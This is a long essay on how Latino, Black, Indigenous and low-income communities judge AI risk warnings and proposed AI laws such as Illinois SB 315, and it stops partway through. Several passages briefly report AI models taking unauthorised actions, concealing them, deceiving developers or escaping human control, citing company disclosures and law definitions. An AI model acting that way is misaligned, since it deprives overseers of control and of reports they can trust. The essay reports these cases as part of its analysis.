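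The gap between those eight in ten and the 60 percent of Latino voters who feared catastrophe does not show that Latinos are calmer than other Americans, because people can want AI kept under control without fearing extinction. The samples also differ. The Associated Press poll covered all adults, while the DDIA poll left out Latinos who were not registered to vote, including everyone without citizenship. Some of those people may have particular reasons to fear what a government could do with AI.

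Two Pew surveys using the same panel of respondents found different levels of negative opinion about AI. In February, 40 percent of adults expected AI to be bad for society. In a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, described in SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*, 52 percent were "more concerned than excited" about the growing use of AI in daily life. Opinion may have worsened between the surveys, but the questions also differed, and a person can be more concerned than excited while still expecting AI's benefits and harms to balance out.

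Poll results also depend on the answers offered. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports an Ipsos poll in which 50 percent of respondents wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, 41 percent a minor role and 9 percent none. In the DDIA poll, 78 percent saw a pressing need for stricter rules and oversight. Latino voters may want more regulation than other Americans do, or many people who would choose a minor role when offered one may also agree that rules should be stricter. To find out, a pollster would have to ask Latino and other voters the same question in the same weeks.

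### General attitudes and particular uses

Groups with histories of institutional abuse are not always more negative about AI than other groups, according to a survey of 742 Americans by Oliver Haimson and colleagues. *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) reports that nonbinary and transgender people had the most negative views. Disabled people were also more negative than others, especially those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions, and women were less positive than men. Black participants, however, were more positive than white participants.

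Haimson suggests that people wary of AI have often encountered systems that "misidentify, exclude or harm them" because of gender or disability. This is plausible for transgender people, because facial recognition software can misgender them. Ungless and colleagues also found that transgender and nonbinary people were more negative about AI, according to *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots.

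Facial recognition has led police to arrest innocent Black people, including in Detroit, so bad experiences alone cannot explain Black participants' answers. The Michigan result also does not look like a fluke, because participants of colour in another American study, *From tools to thieves* (2025), trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. They were also more likely to compare it to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine.

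The pattern changes when researchers ask about a specific harm. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites work by Beets and colleagues in which Black respondents were more concerned than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks. A person can like what a chatbot does for her and still worry about how an insurer or a police force will use similar technology. If a survey asks only about "AI", she has to decide which of these uses she is judging.

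The best evidence for this comes from a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute. They ran it between 25 October and 24 November 2024, drawing the sample from a randomly selected panel, and 62 percent of those invited took part. They also recruited extra people from groups that surveys often miss, which gave them 433 Asian, 198 Black and 1,319 low-income respondents. They described eight uses of AI and asked how beneficial and how concerning each one was, rather than asking about AI as a whole.

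The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) shows that 39 percent of the public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57 percent of Black and 52 percent of Asian respondents. The 18-point gap between Black respondents and the public is unlikely to be due to chance. Black respondents (66 percent) and Asian respondents (62 percent) were also more likely than the public (54 percent) to worry about false accusations. However, 91 percent of the public thought the technology beneficial, so many people expected it to help catch criminals and were still worried about it.

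People on lower incomes were also more likely to think the concerns about a technology outweighed its benefits, even after controlling for other demographic characteristics. The share of the public concerned about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44 percent in 2022/23 to 59 percent, although the two samples are not fully comparable. Only 18 percent had heard of this use before, so most people were reacting to the survey's description rather than to knowledge of an actual system.

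The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organisations, surveyed 1,000 US adults online from 13 to 20 May 2026, with extra samples of 100 people each from the Black, Latino, Indigenous, and Asian American and Pacific Islander populations. Three quarters of adults favoured making companies prove that the AI they use in decisions on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability. Support was 81 percent among Black respondents, 76 percent among Indigenous, 75 percent among white, 69 percent among Latino and 63 percent among Asian American respondents. Black respondents were also more likely than white respondents to favour the rule strongly (62 percent compared with 50 percent).

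The high overall support is less informative than the differences in intensity, because few people will tell a pollster that they favour discrimination and the question mentions no drawbacks to the rule. People who thought AI would help them were at least as keen on the rule as people who expected harm (81 and 73 percent). This fits the Michigan finding, because someone can be optimistic about AI and still want strict limits on its use.

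### What the group figures cannot show

Most national surveys contain very few Indigenous people, and Gottfried and colleagues give no separate figures for them. People who identify only as American Indian or Alaska Native make up about 1 percent of the US population, so a sample of 5,119 would include around 50. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half of the group held a given view, the margin would be 14 points either way with 50 people and 10 points with 100. These figures don't account for weighting, which adjusts a sample to match the population.

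This limits what one can conclude from the Leadership Conference poll. It found that 57 percent of Indigenous and 67 percent of white respondents wanted the government to test AI systems for bias before their use in hiring, housing and lending. Indigenous Americans may be less willing to give the government that task, which would make sense given their history with it, but a sample of about a hundred could produce the same gap by chance. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes, so most cannot have had a member in the sample.

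Broad survey categories hide smaller communities. The Leadership Conference poll would group a Marshall Islander in Arkansas with Americans of Chinese or Indian descent. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges the same problem with its Asian category, which combines people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese origin. Its researchers wanted at least 380 people from each minority group they studied, but the panel they chose, after considering nine survey providers, had only 353 Black members. They invited all of them and 198 replied. A later British survey of 2,911 adults, in December 2025, included 250 Black respondents, according to Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*. That is still too few to reliably compare, for example, Caribbean and Somali families.

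Language narrows some samples further. Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers, whose optimism may not extend to immigrants who speak little English. By contrast, DDIA polled 3,000 Latino adults in English and Spanish in 2024 (*TAKEAWAYS*). Online panels can also miss people who rarely use the internet. The British researchers interviewed 222 people by telephone and still thought they had too few respondents with weak digital skills.

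Even a much larger sample would not show whether past abuse caused a difference between groups. The national surveys recorded race, income and other characteristics, but not whether an institution had abused the respondent or their family. Race is a poor substitute for that information because Black and white Americans differ in average age, income, religion and party as well as in history, and any of these could affect their views of AI.

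Averages can also hide a strong effect on the people an institution harmed. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly accused a fifth of a community, and 80 percent of those people distrust AI, compared with 40 percent of everybody else. The community's average would be 48 percent, only 8 points higher than in a community with no such history, even though the accusation had doubled distrust among its victims. A survey of 200 people from the community might not detect the difference. Asking respondents whether they had been accused would let researchers compare the two groups directly.

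One small study did ask about harm by institutions. In February and March 2025, a laboratory at Hunter College in New York surveyed 58 Black women, using a standard scale of attitudes to AI and a scale of trauma passed down through generations. Guillemet and Korpan (2025) describe the preliminary results in *Beyond the blank slate*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. While 94 percent of respondents were impressed by what AI can do, 53 percent were anxious about its future use. Only 15 percent supported its use by law enforcement, and 6 percent believed organisations use it ethically. Women who reported harm from institutions were far more likely to mistrust AI.

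Guillemet and Korpan see this mistrust as a result of lived experience. The association supports this explanation, but the study cannot establish it. They recruited the women through community and personal networks, had no comparison group, and had not yet published the study when they described it. The 6 percent is three or four women. Women with a more negative view of institutions in general may also have been more likely to both recall harm and distrust AI. The study is more useful as a model for a larger survey that could ask a random sample both sets of questions.

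### Demanding rules from a distrusted government

Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher in Utah who took part in the Associated Press poll, told reporters that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted and that "we need to try to do something". She also thought "anyone back in Washington is weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". Many people share both views. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of opinion research in the United States and Britain, found broad support for regulation but also doubts that either companies or governments could carry it out effectively on their own.

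Among Latino voters, 78 percent wanted stricter rules and 73 percent did not express trust in Congress, so at least 51 percent were in both groups. These answers are compatible. A voter can expect Congress to do a mediocre job and still want rules if she thinks companies would behave worse without them, especially if she trusts companies even less than Congress.

She may also want someone other than Congress to check AI systems. Two thirds of the Latino voters favoured independent review and approval before release. In Britain, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89 percent of the public supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers in a later Ada Lovelace Institute poll. In the institute's 2024 survey with the Turing Institute, 58 percent chose an independent regulator as among those who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, and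 the same share chose the companies themselves. People seem to want several bodies to share the work, which is sensible if they do not fully trust any of them.

Many also want protection in case the regulator fails. In the 2024 survey, 65 percent said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal against its decisions. The applicant in the earlier example stood to lose nine times what she could gain, so relying on the benefits system was worthwhile only if it worked properly more than 90 percent of the time. If an appeal would reliably recover two thirds of her loss, she would risk only three times her possible gain, and the threshold would fall to 75 percent. She thinks the system works properly 80 percent of the time, so she could then rely on it without trusting the officials any more than before.

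In *Great (public) expectations*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Parker (2025) argues that making AI "safe before sale" is essential to public confidence. The 2024 survey offers some support, since 72 percent of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. But they were predicting their own reactions, and the figure is for the public as a whole, so it does not settle the doubt that Knowles and colleagues raise about people who have known the law mainly as a source of inequality. Half of the British respondents felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27 percent felt that they did.

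## How warnings of AI catastrophe are received

In 2023, scientists and technology executives signed the same one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But Latino voters in the DDIA poll were far more likely to trust scientists than technology chief executives. Many listeners will therefore give the warning more weight when it comes from a scientist, though how much more depends on what they distrust about the executives.

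### What distrust does to a warning

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. She hears a warning from a source she believes warns 90 percent of the time when a danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The source would warn about 90 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones, so half of its warnings would be right. After hearing the warning, she should therefore put the chance of danger at 50 percent.

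Now suppose she thinks the source warns 60 percent of the time when there is no danger, perhaps because alarm brings it publicity. It would still warn about 90 dangerous technologies, but also about 540 safe ones. Only 90 of its 630 warnings would be right, so her belief should rise to just 14 percent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, gives the same results. If *D* is the danger and *W* the warning, then

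P(*D* | *W*) = P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*W* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*W* | not *D*) P(not *D*)].

The same distrust also weakens reassurances. If each source always either warns or reassures, a reassurance from the reliable source should lower the listener's belief in the danger from 10 percent to about 1 percent. A reassurance from the source that exaggerates should lower it only to about 3 percent, because that source reassures people about fewer than half of the safe technologies.

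People may also suspect a source of hiding dangers, so the table includes one that warns of a real danger only 20 percent of the time.

| Listener's opinion of the source | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after a reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Exaggerates | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Conceals | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

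When a source is known to conceal danger, its reassurances leave people nearly as worried as before. *Unregulated AI Technology Hurts Black America More Than it Helps*, a commentary on the website of the Baltimore radio station Praise Baltimore, shows this distrust. It notes that politicians of both parties once told the public to trust social media companies and the market, and it blames those companies for harassment and voter suppression that reached Black communities early. It treats that experience as a reason to reject similar assurances about AI.

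A distrustful listener can still be very worried. If she initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 percent, a warning from a source that exaggerates would raise her estimate to 50 percent, the same level a more trusting listener reached from 10 percent. A poll asking both women how much they feared AI would record the same answer and would not show whom they trusted.

Several warnings together can raise a listener's estimate of the risk even if she distrusts each source. Six warnings from sources that exaggerate would raise it from 10 percent to about 56 percent if the sources were independent, meaning that they didn't share the same reasons for being wrong. Executives who compete for the same investors share such reasons, so six of their signatures may be little more evidence than one. A warning from a university scientist or an employee who has resigned would add more.

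### Admission or advertising

Courts often give extra weight to an admission against interest, because people seldom invent facts that damage them. An AI company's warning looks like such an admission because it invites regulation, may frighten customers, and can put the company at odds with the government. Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* reports that President Trump dismissed alarm about AI as a "hoax" two days after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026.

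A warning of catastrophe can also work as an advertisement, since it implies that the product is very powerful. The philosopher Seth Lazar and two computing specialists published a reply on the day of the 2023 statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) advised people to be wary of those who want both to profit from bringing fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters". They thought the rules that industry leaders were asking for would strengthen those leaders' position. An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark added that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they already cause.

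In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that talk of extinction does not threaten a company's business. If AI remains controllable, they reason, profits are safe, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. They are right about the talk, but some rules that might follow from it, such as a ban on training larger models, would threaten the business a great deal.

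Lazar and colleagues also propose a test of executives' sincerity. They argue that executives who really believe current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. An executive could answer that a less careful rival would then take the lead. This answer should not much change a listener's opinion of the executive's sincerity, because someone who only wanted to keep the revenue might give it as readily as someone who feared AI.

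What a company says or does is stronger evidence of danger if it would have been unlikely without that danger. A general statement that AI could destroy humanity is easy to make and might have appeared anyway. A call for the whole industry to slow down is better evidence, but a company that is ahead may expect to stay ahead if everyone slows together. Disclosures of particular failures are better still. OpenAI has described six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, including unauthorised actions and concealment, according to a column in the South Florida Times. Such disclosures embarrass the company, and outsiders can ask for details.

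Spending is also evidence of whether a company believes its own warning, depending on what the money buys. The same column reports that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture plan to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic's development process, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. A company that believed its warning might well do this. But a consultancy that invests jointly with the company it evaluates has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly, and a listener who suspects concealment will notice that.

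Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as advertising. Two of the pieces discussed below, both from Black newspapers, quote his charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives".

### The complaint that catastrophe crowds out present harm

Some critics object that the warnings draw attention away from other subjects. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates, argues that the debate has moved from real harm to "so-called 'existential risk'" and leaves out the people whom AI will affect most, including racialised groups, migrants and disabled people. The essay describes "AI safety" in its current sense as a distraction from the fact that AI does not affect everyone equally. Its writers had worked since the mid-2010s on facial recognition and on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.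 They want companies to assess how their systems affect human rights, and they want people to have a way to obtain a remedy.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues suggest that talk of catastrophe may distract from AI's present harms because it "sells too well" and makes a biased algorithm look trifling next to the end of humanity. They also think it draws investors towards philosophers who study future threats. They propose working with the communities that experience AI's harms directly and giving those communities' own solutions more prominence.

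Müller and Spielkamp believe the more basic problem is how some people calculate priorities. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future and AI has a 1 percent chance of preventing that. The expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so on this view no present injustice could come first. They add that the 1 percent would be a guess, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate it.

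Their criticism is strong against anyone who reasons in this way, but few people need to consider a trillion descendants to worry about extinction. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The 1 percent figure is still doubtful, which is a reason to be cautious about it, and the true risk could be higher or lower.

The complaint also comes from outside rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* attributes the framing of AI as an existential risk to wealthy parties in the global North, and accuses it of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. At a 2026 summit in Athens, Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition told Deseret News (2026)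 that chatbots disproportionately harm Black and brown children, and called it "baffling" that nobody was talking about it.

Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that present harms were more urgent because most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI was still some way off. That argument is weaker now that Coxon speaks of the end of the decade and Christiano of the very near term. Critics can still make it if they doubt these dates, but otherwise they need another reason to put present harms first, such as the certainty of those harms.

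### Accepting the danger and naming another culprit

In October 2026 the Chicago Crusader, a Black newspaper, published an editorial that takes the warnings seriously. It describes Coxon's resignation and a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and says "They are right." But it also advises readers to "Keep the fear. Fix the address." It argues that "Black Chicago cannot wait on the end of the world" because AI is already used in medicine, mortgages and policing.

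The editorial places responsibility with the companies, police forces and lenders that use AI. One of its examples is Michael Williams, a 65-year-old man who spent nearly a year in jail after ShotSpotter, a system of street microphones used to detect gunfire, picked up a noise. According to the editorial, the software classified the noise as a firecracker and an employee changed the label to a gunshot. The city paid Williams $500,000 in March 2026. The case fits the argument well because, on this account, a person made the decisive error and the use of a machine made it seem more authoritative.

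If the machine itself is to blame, the obvious rule is to test whether it might escape control. The Crusader instead blames the people in charge. It wants executives to testify under oath, fines that "a billionaire can feel", and a federal civil rights law for AI. It also wants to widen SB 315, a new Illinois law that requires independent audits of AI from 2028. The editorial complains that the auditors will only ask whether the machines might end the world and "[n]ot whether they are ending us".

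The Crusader editorial is weaker for treating biased lending and deceptive AI as a single danger. An audit of lending decisions would not reveal that a model was deceiving its developers. The editorial's call for both audits is more convincing than its suggestion that a biased credit score makes Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, unnecessary.

Barbara Reynolds, an ordained minister and former USA Today columnist, also blames people. In a September 2026 column in the Westside Gazette, she compares AI to a match, which can warm a house or burn it down, and writes that any evil lies in "the people and corporations behind it". She notes that technology billionaires are paying for President Trump's ballroom, and argues that this closeness helps keep meaningful limits off the industry. She is as suspicious of reassurance as she is of the companies. Trump had said the only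 protection needed was a president with a high IQ, and Reynolds writes that viewers were left wondering whom he meant.

### The danger as a reason to slow down

Unlike the Crusader, Reynolds writes mostly about the future danger. She begins with Martin Luther King Jr.'s 1963 warning that scientific power without spiritual guidance would become a Frankenstein's monster. She then reports that the National Black Church Initiative, which she says brings together 150,000 African American and Latino congregations, wants Congress to slow the advance towards superintelligence. She explains that the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders would still let people use AI to improve an essay or make a video.

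Her concern predates Coxon. She had already written a column, *Is Artificial Intelligence Becoming Smarter Than Humans?*, about the 2023 call for a pause. Here distrust of AI companies and fear of AI support each other. Someone who thinks the companies put profit before people has more reason to expect them to build something dangerous, and so may start with a higher estimate of the danger than someone who trusts them.

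Some Latino church leaders have also spoken about advanced AI, though less sharply. Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, signed a letter urging President Trump to help guide the technology. Christianity Daily's *Evangelical Leaders Urge Trump to Form Council on AI’s Ethical Challenges* describes the letter as optimistic about AI while acknowledging the risks of machines more intelligent than people. The letter and its signatures appear under the title *Christianity in the Age of AI* on a website of the Future of Life Institute, which also published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The signatures may partly reflect the institute's skill in finding allies, but they still show that the leaders were willing to express the concern publicly.

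Religious belief can also make people suspicious of those who warn of AI catastrophe. Mint's *AI has a god problem* reports that some Christians see hubris in technology leaders who expect to get very rich from AI and suggest that it is safe only under their control. A believer could share the leaders' fear of AI but reject that suggestion.

### A place in the decisions

A Chicago educator whose students are nearly all Black and from low-income families wrote a column that appeared first in the Chicago Defender and then in the South Florida Times. He writes that AI could cure cancer and could kill us, and he takes both possibilities seriously. He cites a United Nations scientific panel that described the attack on Hugging Face as one of the clearest warnings yet of how people might lose control of AI. He also wants protection against discrimination, help for workers whose jobs change, and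 training for teachers. About 60 percent of schools that serve mostly students of colour train at least some teachers in AI, compared with 75 percent of mostly white schools.

He mainly demands that Black people help make the decisions. They hold 8 percent of technology jobs and 3 percent of the industry's top executive posts, he writes, although they are about 12 percent of the workforce. He noticed that almost nobody on stage at a large AI safety gathering in Washington was Black. Unlike Reynolds, who supports a slowdown, he thinks that development "does not necessarily have to stop for responsibility to accelerate", and he gives Anthropic some credit for its plan to admit evaluators.

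Adolphus Lacey, a Baptist pastor in Brooklyn, also wants Black churches to meet with those who build AI, but he is much more enthusiastic about the technology. In *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, Lacey (2026) says he writes his sermons by hand and then asks ChatGPT which parts might confuse a newcomer to the faith. He urges other pastors to start using such tools now. OpenAI has featured him in a report on religion and AI, which readers may want to consider when weighing his advice.

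None of these speakers can report what a whole community believes. A newspaper's editorial gives the opinion of its editors. The figure of 150,000 congregations measures the size of a coalition, not its members' views on superintelligence. Even pastors in one city can disagree about a single product. EURweb's *Black Baptist Pastors Take on Waymo* reports that several pastors in Washington oppose driverless taxis because the taxis could take work from drivers and reduce human contact. But Thomas Bowen of Shiloh Baptist Church sees an advantage in them, because human taxi drivers have passed him by because he is Black.

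### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public by measuring whether people who had just read about it cared less about present harms. Their three experiments included 10,800 people, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

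One group in each experiment read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

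The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. In the third study, which compared all the ratings, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

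One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold (*P* = 0.051).

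The drop did not recur in the third study, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely in that sample. Half the people in the second study were British, which may explain some of the difference. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, and some evidence that it makes them slightly more concerned about AI in general.

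Hoes and Gilardi's results are weaker evidence about communities with a history of abuse. Their samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, but not by race or experience of mistreatment. Participants saw a few headlines once, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate themselves very concerned about every risk at once, whereas budgets and parliamentary time are limited. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

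### Money and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Many of the critics were making claims about these all along. Müller and Spielkamp note that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, put $336 million into AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

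These facts show that people worried about catastrophe have money and access. To show distraction, one would also need to know how the money and the senator's time would otherwise have been spent. Research on biased algorithms lost a great deal if the donors would have given the $336 million to civil rights groups, but nothing if they would have spent it on preventing pandemics. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that people who work on AI safety dispute the imbalance, and that the two camps disagree about how far one side's gain is the other's loss.

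According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people worried about extinction long feared that taking up ordinary concerns such as job losses might push extinction out of legislation. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs and similar concerns are what people feel now, and that "[i]t doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet."

Laws passed so far do not clearly confirm either fear. Illinois has limited its new audits to catastrophe, if the Crusader describes them correctly, but it also has a law against biased hiring software, HB 3773. The editorial criticises that law as too weak, which is different from saying that catastrophe took its place. In Europe, research on present harms helped to shape the AI Act, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). The paper compares manifestos by an organisation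 that warns of extinction, an investor who opposes regulation and an institute that studies present harms, and argues that each way of describing AI narrows the policies that seem possible. Comparing three texts can show how this narrowing works in an argument, but it cannot establish how often it happens in a legislature.

Better evidence would come from counting hearings, staff and grants for each subject before and after the warnings of 2023, ideally comparing places where politicians took up the warnings to different degrees. Meanwhile, in July 2026, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and other organisations asked a commission of House Democrats to make civil rights protections the foundation of any comprehensive AI law. If the commission agreed, a bill written in response to fears of catastrophe would also have to address discrimination.

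Work on AI's current harms may also help with catastrophic risks, and vice versa. The civil society group Fidutam told Congress in its *AI Insight Forum Statement* that dealing with current problems will "feed into a long-term safety agenda". Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should expect a society that neglects AI's present risks to manage future ones. Inspectors with a right to see a company's records could use it to investigate both kinds of risk, although they would need different skills for each.

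### Who has most to lose, and who may speak for them

Bristow and colleagues quote a critic who says elites take an interest in extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Someone worried about catastrophe can reply that if everyone else would suffer first, the groups that institutions have already harmed have the most to lose, so preventing a catastrophe is also a matter of justice for them.

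Whether poor communities have more to gain than rich ones from preventing an AI catastrophe depends on the catastrophe. Suppose AI helped somebody create a pandemic that killed 2 percent of people with savings and good hospitals nearby, and 10 percent of people without them. Poor communities would then have five times as much to gain from prevention, per person, as rich ones. Extinction would kill everyone, so the difference would disappear. The argument is therefore strongest for disasters that leave survivors, whereas the best-known warnings emphasise extinction.

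Even where the argument holds, it shows only that these communities have an interest in prevention, not how they would rank that interest against protection from wrongful arrest or the loss of a home, or which precautions they would accept. It also does not give anyone else the authority to decide these questions for them. A doctor who knows that a patient has more to lose from an illness than anyone else still needs the patient's consent to operate.

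The AI safety movement has often acted without consulting the public. The publication Transformer describes a field built on the idea that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. At a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026, its reporter found between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "nearly all white". A movement with so few members from the communities it says it would protect can warn them of the danger, but it has little basis for saying what their priorities are.

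The same objection applies to critics who present fear of extinction as a preoccupation of the privileged, since they too are describing what other people care about. The Crusader's editors and Reynolds take the danger seriously, and most Latino voters in the DDIA poll feared a catastrophe.

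## How communities judge proposed AI rules

People who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may still reject a rule meant to prevent one because of which harms it covers, who wrote it, who enforces it or who bears its burdens. Researchers have hardly measured how communities with histories of abuse judge particular AI laws on these points. Most of the evidence comes from the text of the laws and from what editors, campaigners and residents say about them.

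### Which harms a rule covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year.

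The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, covers only the risk of a very large disaster. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The AI model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

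Most of the harm that automated systems have already done to abused communities falls outside this definition. A wrongful arrest in Detroit is excluded because it affects one family at a time. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts worth more than US$1 billion, would also be excluded because it used simple division and harmed people through individual bills. The definition also leaves out lawful federal activity, because states have little power over federal agencies. Marshallese people may find that exception hard to accept, since the United States tested nuclear weapons in their islands as official policy.

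The proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act deals with discrimination. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, reintroduced it with other Democrats in December 2025. She said Black Americans "need to be able to trust" that a biased algorithm will not deny them a loan or a job, according to TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans* (2025).

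Under the U.S. House bill *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a company could break the law without intending to discriminate. Suppose tenant-screening software rejects 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white ones. Its developer would have to show that the software was necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as predicting unpaid rent. Even then, the software would be unlawful if another method could serve that purpose with a smaller gap in rejection rates.

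Before releasing such software, the developer would judge for itself whether harm was plausible. If it decided that harm was plausible, an independent auditor would have to examine how the software worked, whether the developer had tested it on different demographic groups, and whether it had consulted the communities affected. If not, the developer would only have to send its reasoning to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. A developer that wanted to avoid an audit would therefore have a reason to conclude that harm was not plausible.

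The bill has another weakness for communities that the police have abused. It covers decisions about policing and immigration, but it defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an algorithm for a commercial act. A company that sold facial recognition software to Detroit's police would have to obey the bill, while the police department that used it probably would not.

| | Illinois SB 315 | AI Civil Rights Act |
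| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Signed in July 2026 | Introduced in December 2025, not passed |
| Main harm covered | Mass death, injury or damage from one incident | Discrimination in important decisions about people |
| Who must comply | The largest AI developers | Developers and commercial users of algorithms |
| What auditors examine | Whether the company met the law's safety-planning duties and followed its own plan | How the algorithm works and whom it could harm |
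| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Individuals, states and the Federal Trade Commission |

The Illinois auditors check whether a company has written the required plan and followed it, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Their task is narrower than the Chicago Crusader suggested when it complained that they would ask only whether machines might end the world.

The usual reply to the complaint about discrimination is that separate harms need separate laws, because auditors need different skills for each. SB 315 also leaves a company's duties under other laws in place. A short law is easier to pass, too. Akerman, a law firm, called SB 315 "intentionally modest" and said it covers risks that few people would want to leave unregulated. Adding rules on lending and policing might have lost SB 315 the votes it needed.

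This reply works only if legislators pass both laws. Clarke's bill went to two House committees on the day she introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), and the Chicago Crusader was still urging Congress to pass it in October 2026. US law already forbids discrimination in lending and housing, whether or not a computer is involved. But according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act*, most people never learn that an AI system played a part in a decision about them, so they cannot use this protection.

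Some of that protection may also shrink. Common Cause and eight other organizations (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September about a bill that would let financial firms obtain exemptions from existing laws while they tested AI. They warned against letting firms "experiment on people without the expectation of enforcement". If Congress weakens civil rights law while states strengthen laws against catastrophe, a community has good reason to say that its safety came second.

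### Who enforces it

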